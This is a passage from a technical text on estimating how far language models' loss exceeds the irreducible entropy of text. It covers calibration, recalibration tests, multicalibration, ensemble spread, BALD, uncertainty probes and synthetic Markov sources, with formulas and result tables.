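*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) credits this three-part split to Kull and Flach (2015). Bröcker had earlier built on ideas of DeGroot and Fienberg to split the loss differently, as uncertainty minus resolution plus reliability, where reliability is the calibration error (*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, 2008). His split holds for every strictly proper score, meaning every loss whose expected value is lowest only at the true probabilities.

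"Uncertainty" here is the expected score of a forecaster who always predicts the overall frequencies, as *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022) explains. This is a different quantity from the irreducible loss, and for the coins it is 0.693 nats. Resolution measures how far the outcome frequencies in each group depart from the overall ones. For the overconfident predictor, the sum is 0.693 − 0.368 + 0.145 = 0.470. Uncertainty minus resolution equals the irreducible loss plus the grouping loss, which Bröcker's terms do not separate.

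### The recalibration test

1. Freeze the predictor and record its full predicted distributions on held-out documents, along with the outcomes.
2. Divide the documents into two halves.
3. On one half, fit a correction that takes a predicted distribution and returns an adjusted one. It must not see the context or the model's internal activations.
4. On the other half, subtract the corrected loss from the original loss.
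5. Swap the halves, repeat and average the two gains.

If the correction turns $q_X$ into $a_X$, the expected gain is

$$
L(q) - L(a) = \mathbb{E}_X\,\mathrm{KL}(c_X\|q_X) - \mathbb{E}_X\,\mathrm{KL}(c_X\|a_X),
$$

which is the calibration error minus whatever error the correction leaves behind. The gain is therefore a lower bound on the calibration error, and so on the excess loss. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) proves that the best possible correction outputs $c_X$, and that the rest of the loss does not depend on the correction.

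### Forty-five public models

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues ran this test on 45 Pythia, DataDecide, Qwen and Delphi models, using their 96 documents from August 2026. The simplest correction adjusts the probability of the most likely token and rescales the others in proportion. It reduced the loss by at most 0.044 per cent, for Pythia-12B, and made the largest Delphi model very slightly worse.

They also tried three corrections that act on the whole distribution. Temperature scaling raises all probabilities to the same power and renormalizes them. Vector scaling gives each token's log probability its own scale and offset. The third is a small neural network that adds a learned adjustment to the log probabilities. For these results, they fitted each correction to 140 documents, 92 of them from outside the original sample.

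| Model | Temperature | Vector | Neural network | Largest gain as a share of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | −0.014 | 3.614 | 1.828 | 0.33% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.263 | 0.784 | 0.570 | 0.11% |
| Delphi-447M | 0.038 | 2.972 | 2.123 | 0.31% |
| Delphi-9.7B | −0.002 | 0.864 | 0.409 | 0.13% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.023 | 0.124 | 0.116 | 0.02% |

The gains are in thousandths of a bit per byte. No correction reduced any model's loss by as much as 0.34 per cent.

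These gains are far smaller than the excess loss. Vector scaling lowers the loss of Qwen2.5-72B by about 0.00009 nats per byte, but the loss of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base on the same documents is 0.0615 nats per byte lower than Qwen's. Comparison with this reference model therefore shows about 700 times as much excess loss as the recalibration test does.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' character-level models show the same pattern. With only 256 possible outcomes and two million held-out bytes, the researchers could use a more flexible correction, a network with 131,584 parameters. They applied it to the pooled predictions of models with different random seeds. For the smallest models, it removed 0.59 to 0.68 per cent of the estimated excess over an assumed floor of 0.593 bits per byte. For the largest, it removed 0.02 to 0.08 per cent. In one of the largest settings, this was about 0.0001 bits per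 byte of an estimated excess of 0.4.

Many papers report expected calibration error instead. It is computed by sorting predictions into bins by the probability of the top token and averaging the absolute gap between that probability and the actual accuracy. It ranged from 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points across the ten Pythia models. Because excess loss grows with the square of the error, a uniform gap of 1.6 points at a confidence of 50 per cent adds only 0.0005 nats per token to the loss. The measure also leaves out how the model divides the remaining probability among the other tokens.

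### What a small gain leaves open

A small gain may mean that the correction was too weak or had too little data. For Pythia-70M, an earlier version of the neural-network correction, fitted on fewer documents, raised the loss by 0.246 bits per byte. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues rejected that correction based on separate validation text, so the gain was zero. A smaller and more strongly regularized network later produced a gain of 0.0018 bits, and vector scaling produced 0.0036.

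For language models, the boundary between calibration error and grouping loss is also partly artificial. A prediction is a list of tens of thousands of probabilities, and two different contexts almost never produce the same list. Each context then forms its own group, so $c_X$ equals $p_X$, the grouping loss is zero and all of the excess loss counts as calibration error. Removing all of it would require a lookup table from each list to the correct probabilities, which nobody can fit when each list occurs only once. In practice, calibration tests detect only errors that follow a simple pattern across many predictions.

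Training on log loss tends to remove calibration errors. A network that could lower its loss by making all its predictions slightly less confident can usually learn to do so. We would therefore expect a well-trained model of any size to be well calibrated, including one much too small to predict the text well.

### When predicted entropy equals the loss

The average entropy of a predictor's distributions is the loss to expect if those distributions are correct. For a perfect predictor, this average and the measured loss both equal the irreducible loss. But the two can also match for a model whose loss is well above the irreducible loss.

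Calibration alone is enough to make them equal. Within a group of contexts that share a prediction, the average loss is $\sum_y c_X(y)\log\frac{1}{q_X(y)}$. If $c_X = q_X$, this is the entropy of $q_X$, so

$$
L(q) = \mathbb{E}_X\,H(q_X) = H(Y\mid X) + \text{grouping loss}.
$$

The predicted entropy and the loss of the predictor that always gives the coins 0.5 are both 0.693 nats. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give the example of a model that ignores the context and predicts the overall token frequencies.

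Even full calibration is more than the equality requires. Let $q_\beta$ be the prediction after temperature scaling, proportional to $q^\beta$. At the value of $\beta$ with the lowest loss, the derivative is zero, which means that

$$
\mathbb{E}_X\sum_y p_X(y)\log q_X(y) = \mathbb{E}_X\sum_y q_{\beta,X}(y)\log q_X(y)
\quad\Longrightarrow\quad
L(q_\beta) = \mathbb{E}_X\,H(q_{\beta,X}).
$$

Tuning one number can thus make a very poor model satisfy the equality. A mismatch is more informative, because it proves the model is miscalibrated. For example, the predictor that gives the coins 0.99 and 0.01 has a predicted entropy of 0.056 nats but a loss of 0.470 nats.

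Scheibner and colleagues compared predicted entropy with loss for their four language models. At long contexts the two agreed closely for three models, while Qwen3 8B's predicted entropy was consistently below its loss. The researchers caution that near-optimal prediction is "not the only explanation" for agreement. For example, entropy and loss agreed for their own 1.7-billion-parameter model, although the other three models predicted the same web pages better. Qwen3 failed the check although its loss was close to that of the better models.

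### The entropy of generated text

A related check compares a model's loss on real text with the entropy of text the model generates. If the model matched the true distribution exactly, its text would be statistically identical to real text and the two figures would be equal. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* reports large differences. The table converts its results to nats per word.

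| Model and training text | Loss on real text | Entropy of generated text |
|---|---|---|
| AWD-LSTM, Penn Treebank | 4.07 | 4.53 |
| CNN-LSTM, One Billion Word benchmark | 3.39 | 3.90 |
| Transformer, One Billion Word benchmark | 3.34 | 3.55 |
| GPT-2, WebText | 3.17 | 4.11 |

The difference grows as the models write more, because their mistakes become part of the context for later words. It proves that a model is imperfect but does not measure its excess loss. The paper describes a model that matches the true distribution except for a small chance at each word of switching permanently to random words. If that chance is one in 1,000 and texts are 1,000 words long, the model's excess loss on real text is at most 0.001 nats per word, but on average 37 per cent of the words it writes are random. If real text has an entropy of 3 nats per word and the vocabulary has 50,000 words, the generated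 text has an entropy of about 5.9 nats per word.

It is again easy to make the entropy of a model's generated text match its loss on real text. The paper proves that raising the model's probabilities for whole texts to a single well-chosen power, and renormalizing, makes the two equal. The resulting entropy is also close to the true entropy rate, but this is guaranteed only to within roughly the original model's excess loss, which is the unknown quantity. The exact procedure requires summing over all possible texts, so the paper tests an approximation that looks one word ahead.

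The entropy of a model's generated text can come to match its loss on real text even as the model gets worse. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) found that in more recent models, the entropy still rises with text length, while the loss stays flat or falls slightly. For Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, instruction tuning and lower sampling temperatures both reduced the entropy but raised the loss. When the entropy starts above the loss, both changes narrow the gap while moving the model further from optimal.

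### Splitting cases that receive the same prediction

To find grouping loss, a test has to look at something besides the prediction. Perez-Lebel and colleagues do this by searching for differences among cases that a classifier treats alike:

1. Sort the cases into about 15 bins by predicted probability.
2. Within each bin, use half the data to fit a decision tree that divides the cases into regions with different outcome frequencies. The tree can use the network's activations just before its output layer.
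3. Measure the outcome frequency in each region on the other half of the data.
4. Calculate how much these frequencies vary within each bin, and subtract the variation that would appear without any grouping loss.

Suppose a classifier gives a bin of cases a probability of 0.7, and the tree finds two equal regions with frequencies of 0.6 and 0.8. The variance between regions, 0.01, is a lower bound on the excess squared error. The corresponding bound for log loss is 0.024 nats. The tree does not detect differences between cases in the same region, so the true grouping loss may be much larger.

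The subtraction in step 4 is essential. With 30 cases per region and a true probability of 0.7 everywhere, chance alone gives the observed frequencies a variance of 0.007. Wide bins also create false grouping loss. If a calibrated classifier's predictions are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, putting them all in one bin adds a variance of 0.021. With 15 equal bins, this falls to about 0.0004.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested 15 image classifiers on ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of objects that the networks had learned to recognize from photographs. Most had substantial grouping loss, and recalibration did not remove it. After recalibration, the ConvNeXt Tiny network was still overconfident in one part of its feature space and underconfident in another. The language model BART showed similar errors when it classified questions on topics it had not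 trained on.

The method found little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on topics that BART had trained on, but it may have missed some. The tree can separate cases only by features still present in the layer it uses, and only along boundaries simple enough for it to learn. If a network discards the mark on a coin in an early layer, no tree at the last layer can recover it. The image tests also covered only the probability that the top answer was correct, not the full distribution.

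### Multicalibration

Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires a predictor to be calibrated within many overlapping subgroups as well as overall. For a yes-or-no outcome, an auditor chooses a class $\mathcal C$ of functions with values between −1 and 1, and looks for the one most strongly related to the predictor's errors:

$$
\alpha = \max_{f\in\mathcal C}\,\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[(y-q)\,f]\,\bigr|.
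$$

If $\alpha$ is zero, the predictor is multicalibrated for that class. Otherwise, the function $f$ that attains $\alpha$ shows how to improve the predictor. Since $|f| \le 1$, the average of $(p-q)^2$ is at least $\alpha^2$, so by Pinsker's inequality the excess log loss is at least $2\alpha^2$ nats.

The predictor that always gives the coins 0.5 can be tested with a function that is 1 for coins with one mark and −1 for coins with the other. Then $\alpha$ is 0.4, so the excess loss is at least 0.32 nats, compared with a true value of 0.368 nats. If no function in the class distinguishes the marks, $\alpha$ is zero and the predictor passes the test.

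The bound also works for language models when it is applied to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the next token is a number. Ignoring everything else about the token cannot increase KL divergence, so excess loss on the question is a lower bound on excess loss for the token. As with recalibration, the auditor has to choose the function using one set of documents and measure $\alpha$ on a different set.

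A larger class of functions makes the test stricter. If the class contained every function of the context, only an optimal predictor would pass. But the auditor would then have to rule out every possible pattern in the errors, which is impossible when most contexts occur only once in the data.

### Predicting a model's loss

An auditor can also train a second model to predict the first model's loss on each input. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) compares the second model's estimates with the first model's own estimate, the entropy of its prediction. The second model's advantage is how much it reduces the squared error in estimating the loss.

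Suppose a predictor gives heads a probability of 0.7 for every coin, but half the coins have a true probability of 0.9 and half have 0.5. The predictor is calibrated, and its probabilities imply an expected loss of 0.611 nats on every flip. A second model that can tell the coins apart predicts the predictor's loss more accurately, giving 0.441 nats for the 0.9 coins and 0.780 for the 0.5 coins. It can do this only because it uses information that the predictor missed.

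Gollakota and colleagues prove that this connection is general. For a yes-or-no outcome, let $\ell(y)$ be the loss if the outcome is $y$, and $H(q)$ the predictor's own estimate. Then

$$
\ell(y) - H(q) = (y-q)\,\bigl[\ell(1)-\ell(0)\bigr].
$$

Anything that helps predict the left-hand side must be related to the predictor's error $y-q$, so it reveals a multicalibration failure. For losses between 0 and 1, an advantage of $A$ implies a failure of at least $A/2$. Conversely, a failure of size $\alpha$ in the matching class of functions allows an advantage of at least $\alpha^2$. Log loss has no upper limit, so the theorem applies to it only with limits on the predicted probabilities.

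The failures that the second model can detect depend on its inputs. If it receives only the first network's prediction, it can detect ordinary miscalibration. If it also receives the original input, it can detect multicalibration failures that depend on that input. Adding the first network's activations may let it detect patterns that would be too complicated to compute from the input directly.

The method cannot detect errors in predictions of one half, because the loss is then the same for either outcome and the factor $\ell(1)-\ell(0)$ is zero. A predictor that gives every coin 0.5 always has a loss of 0.693 nats, exactly what its own probabilities imply, so a second model cannot predict the loss any better, even if it uses the mark. A direct multicalibration test would detect this error. Gollakota and colleagues suggest repeating the loss test with several loss functions that miss errors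 at different probabilities.

They tested the idea on two tables of customer records, one on credit defaults with 13 subgroups and one on bank marketing with 15, defined by features such as occupation and education. They trained six types of predictor and four types of loss-predicting model, with squared error as the loss. The loss-predicting models had a larger advantage when the original predictor was worse calibrated in its worst subgroup. For logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, which were well calibrated overall, the advantage was negligible even within subgroups. This suggests that those predictors made few errors that loss-predicting models of this kind could find from the recorded features, but they may still have made more complicated ones.

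Giving the second model extra information makes the test more sensitive but changes what the result means. Gollakota and colleagues describe a hospital that audits an X-ray classifier using doctors' notes and patients' medical histories. A large advantage would show that these records could improve the predictions, but not that the classifier has excess loss given the X-ray alone.

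## Using disagreement between models to detect excess loss

Researchers often divide a predictor's uncertainty into aleatoric uncertainty, which belongs to the source, like the unpredictability of a fair coin, and epistemic uncertainty, which more data or a better model would remove. The average epistemic uncertainty is the excess loss, so measuring it directly would make it unnecessary to know the entropy. The most common approach is to train several models and measure how much they disagree. Two different predictions for the same context cannot both be right, so disagreement proves that there is some excess loss. Agreement does not rule out excess loss, because the models can all make the same wrong prediction.

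### Ensemble spread

Let $\bar L$ be the average loss of an ensemble's members, $L(q_{\text{pool}})$ the loss of their pooled prediction and $H$ the irreducible loss. Adding and subtracting the pool's loss gives

$$
\underbrace{\bar L - H}_{\text{members' average excess}} = \underbrace{\bar L - L(q_{\text{pool}})}_{\text{ensemble spread}} + \underbrace{L(q_{\text{pool}}) - H}_{\text{pool's own excess}}.
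$$

The spread is the members' average loss minus the pool's loss, so the entropy cancels out. The pool is a predictor, so its excess loss cannot be negative, which makes the spread a lower bound on the members' average excess loss. The spread does not measure the pool's own excess loss, which includes any error that all the members share.

The table shows three pairs of predictors for the coin with a 0.7 chance of heads. Each pair's pooled prediction is the average of its two probabilities.

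| Probabilities given to heads | Average excess (nats) | Spread | Pool's own excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.0249 | 0.0249 | 0 |
| 0.55 and 0.65 | 0.0264 | 0.0048 | 0.0216 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.0216 | 0 | 0.0216 |

The average excess is similar in all three cases, but the spread accounts for all of it in one case and none in another. Pooling cancels errors that lie on opposite sides of the truth but leaves most of the error when they lie on the same side.

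Averaging the probabilities is called arithmetic pooling. Geometric pooling averages the log probabilities instead and divides by a constant $Z_X$ so that the results add up to one in each context $X$. For $S$ members,

$$
q_{\text{pool},X}(y) = \frac{1}{Z_X}\prod_{s=1}^S q_{s,X}(y)^{1/S}
\quad\Longrightarrow\quad
\text{spread} = \mathbb{E}_X\left[\log\frac{1}{Z_X}\right].
$$

A geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean of the same numbers, so $Z_X$ is at most 1 and the spread is never negative. The spread depends only on the predictions, so an analyst can compute it for a single context without knowing which outcome followed.

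The bound applies to the average member. A single bad model can raise the spread of an ensemble whose other members are nearly optimal. To bound the excess loss of one model, the analyst can subtract the pool's loss from that model's loss, which treats the pool as a reference model.

### Spread shrinks slowly with model size

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured geometric spread on the August 2026 web text. All of their ensembles except the Qwen pairs consist of models that differ only in random seed, which sets the initial parameters and usually the order of the training data. The Qwen pairs combine two generations of models.

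An ensemble's spread grows with its number of members, $S$. Each spread was therefore multiplied by $S/(S-1)$, the usual correction for a variance estimated from $S$ samples, so that ensembles of different sizes could be compared. The corrected value estimates the spread of a very large ensemble. The corrected values were then fitted to a power law, $cN^{-\gamma}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters in each model.

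| Family | Models per ensemble | Parameters per model | Exponent $\gamma$ | Fall in spread for a tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 6 to 10 | 14 to 405 million | 0.138 | 27% |
| DataDecide, trained on C4 | 3 | 76 million to 1.28 billion | 0.162 | 31% |
| DataDecide, trained on Dolma | 3 | 191 million to 1.28 billion | 0.152 | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 pairs | 2 | 543 million to 14.8 billion | 0.118 | 24% |
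| Delphi | 3 | 447 million to 9.7 billion | 0.200 | 37% |
| Character-level models | 2 or 3 | 0.86 to 170 million | 0.082 | 17% |

These fits depend on the choice of models, although they do not use an estimate of the irreducible loss. The researchers dropped Pythia models whose loss was more than 0.01 nats per byte above the median for their size. In a separate check that averaged the spreads of pairs, keeping those models raised the exponent from 0.138 to 0.169.

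Once the character-level models had about 25 bytes of training text per parameter, more text lowered their loss but hardly changed their spread. Most of the loss that more data could remove was therefore in the hidden part. This makes sense because models trained on the same limited text will miss many of the same patterns.

### How much of the excess is visible

We have to assume a floor to calculate what share of the excess loss the spread reveals. The three Delphi models with 9.7 billion parameters have an average loss of 0.4463 nats per byte, and their pool has a loss of 0.4355, so the measured spread is 0.0108. The corrected spread is 0.0162. For the floor, the table uses the central value and both ends of the range that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted for this text.

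| Assumed floor (nats per byte) | Average excess | Share revealed by the three models | Estimated share for a very large ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.260 | 0.186 | 5.8% | 8.7% |
| 0.317 | 0.129 | 8.4% | 12.6% |
| 0.334 | 0.113 | 9.6% | 14.4% |

A higher floor means a smaller excess, so the same spread makes up a larger share of it. Only the measured 0.0108 is a lower bound on the excess, because the corrected figure assumes that the members are independent samples and that their predictions are close together.

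A strong reference model gives a much better bound here. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base's loss on this text is 0.1125 nats per byte below the Delphi average, about ten times the measured spread. Someone who took the spread to be all of the excess loss would conclude that the Delphi models were within 0.011 nats per byte of optimal.

The visible share rises with model size if the floor is within the fitted range. At the highest floor, the corrected share is 9.3 per cent for the smallest Delphi models and 14.4 per cent for the largest. In the fits for the five public families, the hidden part falls with exponents of 0.24 to 0.33, faster than the spread. With a low enough floor, the total excess would shrink more slowly than the spread, and the visible share would fall with model size. For the public families, the trend reverses at floors between 0.14 and 0.20 nats per byte, below the fitted range.

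If the trend holds over a further hundredfold increase in size, the visible share for Delphi models with a trillion parameters would be 20 per cent, so most of the excess would still be hidden. The range of 11 to 25 per cent accounts only for uncertainty in the floor, not in the fitted spread.

### Ensembles that share part of their training

Training several large models from scratch takes a lot of compute. Late branching uses less by training one model for most of the run, then copying it and training each copy on the remaining data in a different order. The copies start with the same errors and have less time to develop different ones than models trained separately.

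Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested this with their character-level models. If the members share a fraction $f$ of their training, the fraction of the independent-seed spread that they lose is roughly

$$
0.857\,f^{0.445}.
$$

Branching halfway through the run loses about 63 per cent of the spread, and branching with a tenth left loses about 82 per cent. The formula cannot hold at $f = 1$, because identical models have no spread. The formula also comes from small models, with one shared parent and one independent comparison at each size.

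LoRA ensembles share even more, because LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a trained model and trains only small additions to its weight matrices. In these experiments, pairs of LoRA models had 9 to 18 per cent of the spread of independent pairs, yet their pooled predictions had a higher loss than a single model with all its parameters trained further. A small spread can therefore accompany a larger excess loss. Other methods that build an ensemble from variations of one trained network may have the same problem.

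Rewarding disagreement during training does not solve the problem. The researchers branched models late in training and rewarded one member of each pair for differing from the other. The spread rose to between 2.3 and 2.7 times its previous value, but the members' average loss also rose, by 93 to 106 per cent of the added spread. The larger spread was still a valid lower bound on excess loss, but almost all of the increase measured excess loss that the reward had created.

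### Mutual information between outcomes and models

The most common measure of disagreement comes from active learning, where a learner chooses which inputs to have labelled. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) proposes choosing the inputs on which plausible models disagree most about the outcome, and calls the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD. If $\bar q$ is the arithmetic pool, the score for one context is

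$$
\text{BALD} = H(\bar q) - \frac1S\sum_{s=1}^S H(q_s) = \frac1S\sum_{s=1}^S \mathrm{KL}(q_s\|\bar q).
$$

This score is the mutual information between the outcome and which model is correct, if each member of the ensemble is equally likely to be correct. According to *BatchBALD* (2019), a high score means that learning the true label would also provide information about the true parameters.

That is why BALD is often called epistemic uncertainty. The pool's entropy then counts as the total uncertainty, and the members' average entropy as the aleatoric part. For the coin predictors at 0.6 and 0.8, the total is 0.611 nats, the average member entropy is 0.587, and BALD is the difference, 0.024.

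Treating disagreement as a measure of excess loss requires one of the members to be right. Suppose every member ignores the mark that distinguishes the two types of coin from earlier sections and predicts 0.5. BALD is then zero, so the split labels all 0.693 nats of the loss aleatoric, although 0.368 nats are excess. If no model in the family can use the mark, more data would not correct this and would only make the ensemble more confident in 0.5.

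In practice, BALD is close to the spread. In the Delphi fits, BALD at a billion parameters is 0.0228 nats per byte, compared with 0.0249 for geometric spread and 0.0261 for arithmetic spread. But BALD measures how much arithmetic pooling raises the predicted entropy relative to the average member, while arithmetic spread measures how much it lowers the loss. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues prefer spread because it is an exact part of the excess loss.

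### Training one model to output its own uncertainty

Instead of training an ensemble, some methods train a single network to output a distribution over probabilities. For a coin, the network might output a wide distribution centred on 0.75 when it has seen few flips and a narrow one when it has seen many. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) shows that a common way of training such networks rewards them for outputting distributions that are too narrow.

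The training loss draws a probability $\theta$ from the network's distribution $Q$, scores it against the observed outcome $y$ and averages over the draws. Log loss is convex, so by Jensen's inequality

$$
-\log \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}[\theta(y)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}\left[-\log\theta(y)\right].
$$

The network can always match or improve its score by putting all the weight on its average prediction. The difference between the two sides is the arithmetic spread of an ensemble drawn from $Q$, so this training loss directly penalizes spread.

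In the earlier example of eight heads in ten flips, the Bayesian posterior has a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.12.

| Distribution over the chance of heads | Average training loss (nats per flip) |
|---|---|
| Bayesian posterior | 0.546 |
| Complete certainty in 0.75 | 0.507 |
| Complete certainty in 0.80 | 0.500 |

Complete certainty in the observed frequency gives the lowest loss on the training flips, whether there are ten or ten million. Held-out flips do not fix this, because complete certainty in the true probability minimizes the expected loss on them too. Training this way therefore does not reward a network for reporting how little data it has seen.

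Bengs and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the lack of a correct answer to learn from. Outcomes provide evidence about the true probability, but each input has only one such probability, so there is no true distribution over probabilities to sample from. The uncertainty is the learner's own and depends on its prior knowledge and assumptions. Methods that use several labels per input, such as pair prediction, have a more definite target, which is how the true probabilities vary within a group of inputs.

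Adding the KL divergence from $Q$ to a prior distribution solves the problem of false certainty. If the log loss is summed over the data, the $Q$ that minimizes the total is the Bayesian posterior. But the amount of uncertainty now depends on the prior. After the same ten flips, a prior equivalent to having seen 49 heads and 49 tails gives a standard deviation of 0.05 instead of 0.12. The posterior can also become narrow around a wrong answer if the correct one is outside the model family.

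### Predicting errors and subtracting the noise

Observed losses give a network something more definite to learn. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, short for Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction, define epistemic uncertainty as the excess loss at each input. This includes errors that all members of an ensemble share. Their method has three steps:

1. Record the predictor's losses on examples it did not train on.
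2. Train a second model to predict these losses from the inputs. Call its output $e(x)$.
3. Subtract an estimate $a(x)$ of the irreducible loss at the same input, which gives the estimated excess $u(x) = e(x) - a(x)$.

They illustrate the advantage with a Gaussian process, which fits a curve and gives a margin of error around it. The process was fitted to data at both ends of an interval, and its margin in the middle was far too narrow to include the true curve. The second model, trained on the process's actual errors, gave more reasonable uncertainty estimates.

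Step 3 subtracts $a(x)$, an estimate of the entropy, which is the unknown quantity in this problem. If $a(x)$ is 0.02 nats too high on average, the estimated excess is 0.02 nats too low. More data for the second model would not correct this error, because $e(x)$ would only converge to the expected loss, which includes the entropy.

Lahlou and colleagues consider three cases. If the input fully determines the outcome, $a(x)$ is zero and the predicted loss is all excess. If someone can observe several outcomes for the same input, as in repeated laboratory experiments, the variance of those outcomes gives $a(x)$ for squared error. Otherwise, they suggest setting $a(x)$ to zero and using the predicted loss as a pessimistic estimate of the excess loss. This estimate can still rank inputs if the noise is similar for all of them. In text, some words are almost certain and others are very uncertain,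 so ranking by predicted loss would mostly pick out unpredictable words.

*DEUP* also covers learners that keep acquiring data. Each new example provides an out-of-sample error before the predictor trains on it, but that error soon goes out of date as the predictor changes. The second model is therefore also given information about the current training set, such as how dense it is near $x$ and how much an ensemble disagrees there. In tests, the input alone was not enough for reliable estimates.

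A revised version of the paper argues that this information also addresses the concerns raised by Bengs and colleagues. The argument has some merit, because the second model learns from real errors and its training does not reward it for reporting certainty, but it does not provide the missing $a(x)$.

### Probing for what a larger model knows

Some uncertainty is easy to classify. The sentence "Vänern is the largest lake in" has one correct continuation, so a model that hesitates lacks knowledge, while "Vänern is" could continue in many ways. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, tested whether a small model's internal activations distinguish such cases. They used a larger model to supply the answers:

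1. Run both models on text that neither trained on, mainly Wikipedia articles created after their training data ended.
2. Keep the tokens on which the small model's predicted entropy is between 2 and 3 bits.
3. Label a token "epistemic" if the larger model's entropy is close to zero, and "aleatoric" if it is also between 2 and 3 bits. Discard the rest.
4. Train a linear probe, a weighted sum of the small model's activations, to predict the label.

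They balanced the two labels and matched the preceding tokens so that the probe could not succeed just by learning, for example, that the word after a full stop is hard to predict. The table gives the AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random epistemic token above a random aleatoric one. A probe that guessed at random would score 0.5.

| Small and large model | Probe, Wikipedia | Small model's entropy, Wikipedia | Probe, computer code |
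|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B and 30B | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| LLaMA 7B and 65B | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| Pythia 1.4B and 12B | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.67 |

The probes were trained only on Wikipedia, so the results on code suggest that they learned more than patterns specific to one kind of text. But discarding the intermediate tokens made the task easier. When Ahdritz and colleagues kept those tokens and divided the labels at 1 bit, accuracy for the second LLaMA pair fell from 85 per cent to about 75 per cent.

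They also tried a method that needs no larger model. They gave the small model a prompt with one of its candidate answers filled in, then repeated the prompt. They expected the model to copy the answer more readily when it lacked knowledge than when many answers were possible. The method separated the two cases with an AUC of 0.68 to 0.71 for LLaMA 7B, but only 0.53 to 0.54, close to chance, for three small Pythia models.

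None of these scores measures excess loss in nats. The labels also classify uncertainty about a fact that neither model has learned as aleatoric. A probe can therefore identify some of the loss that a larger model would remove, but not how much excess loss would remain.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared how well spread and an adapted version of the probe predicted the average KL divergence from a stronger reference model to the ensemble's members in each context. They fitted each method on some texts and tested it on 1,280 contexts from other texts. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation each method explained, for the largest models tested in each family. A negative value means the method did worse than always predicting the average.

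| Family | Spread | One model's entropy | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.351 | 0.265 | 0.100 |
| DataDecide | 0.273 | 0.127 | −0.083 |
| Qwen | 0.536 | 0.096 | −1.349 |
| Delphi | 0.347 | 0.116 | −1.591 |

Spread did best for the largest public models, but entropy did better than spread for character-level models of every size. The comparison also favours spread in two ways. First, the probe had only 1,152 contexts to learn from and had to fit thousands of weights in the larger models, while the fits for spread and entropy each had two adjustable numbers. Second, spread is part of the target by construction, because in every context the members' average divergence from the reference equals their spread plus the pool's own divergence. The probe's poor scores therefore show that it failed with little training data, and do not contradict the earlier classification results.

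## Testing on synthetic sources whose optimum is known

Researchers choose the true probabilities of a synthetic source, so they can calculate its irreducible loss. They can then test whether a type of model reaches an optimum at all, and whether the estimators in the earlier sections are accurate.

1. Write a program that generates data with chosen probabilities.
2. Calculate the lowest possible loss from those probabilities.
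3. Train the predictor on samples from the program, and generate fresh samples for testing.
4. At each test position, compute the KL divergence from the true next-symbol distribution to the predictor's, and average the results.

The average in step 4 is the excess loss. Subtracting the entropy from the measured loss gives the same answer on average but adds noise, because the measured loss depends on which symbols occur. For the predictor that gives the 0.7 coin a 0.6 chance of heads, the divergence gives the excess loss of 0.0216 nats exactly, while subtraction over 10,000 flips estimates it with a standard error of 0.0019 nats.

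### A two-state Markov chain

In a first-order Markov chain, the next symbol depends only on the current one. Suppose a chain of 0s and 1s has these probabilities:

| Current symbol | Next is 0 | Next is 1 | Entropy of the next symbol (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.325 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.673 |

In the long run, the chain must leave 0 as often as it returns. If $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ are the fractions of time at each symbol, then $0.1\,\pi_0 = 0.4\,\pi_1$, so $\pi_0 = 0.8$ and $\pi_1 = 0.2$. The entropy rate is the average of the row entropies with these weights:

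$$
0.8 \times 0.325 + 0.2 \times 0.673 = 0.395 \text{ nats per symbol}.
$$

A predictor that ignores the current symbol and always gives 1 a probability of 0.2 has a loss of 0.500 nats, of which 0.106 is excess.

### A hidden Markov source

Now suppose the predictor sees only a noisy copy of the chain, in which each symbol has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. This is a hidden Markov source. The best predictor keeps a running probability $b$ that the next hidden state is 1. It gives an observed 1 a probability of $0.1 + 0.8b$, and after observing a 1 it updates $b$ by Bayes' rule and the transition table:

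$$
b \;\leftarrow\; 0.1 + 0.5 \times \frac{0.9\,b}{0.1 + 0.8\,b}.
$$

After observing a 0, the fraction becomes $0.1b/(0.9-0.8b)$. This procedure is called filtering, or the forward algorithm. Starting from $b = 0.2$, it gives the next symbol a 0.532 probability of being 1 after observing 1, 1 and a 0.394 probability after observing 0, 1. Both sequences end in 1, so the best prediction depends on more than the last symbol.

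The entropy rate has no simple formula here, but we can bound it from both sides. The best predictor given only the last few symbols has a loss at or above the entropy rate. If it is also given the hidden state at the first of those symbols, earlier symbols add no information, and its loss is at or below the entropy rate.

| Previous symbols seen | Lower bound (nats) | Upper bound (nats) |
|---|---|---|
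| 1 | 0.5132 | 0.5399 |
| 2 | 0.5354 | 0.5372 |
| 3 | 0.5369 | 0.5371 |

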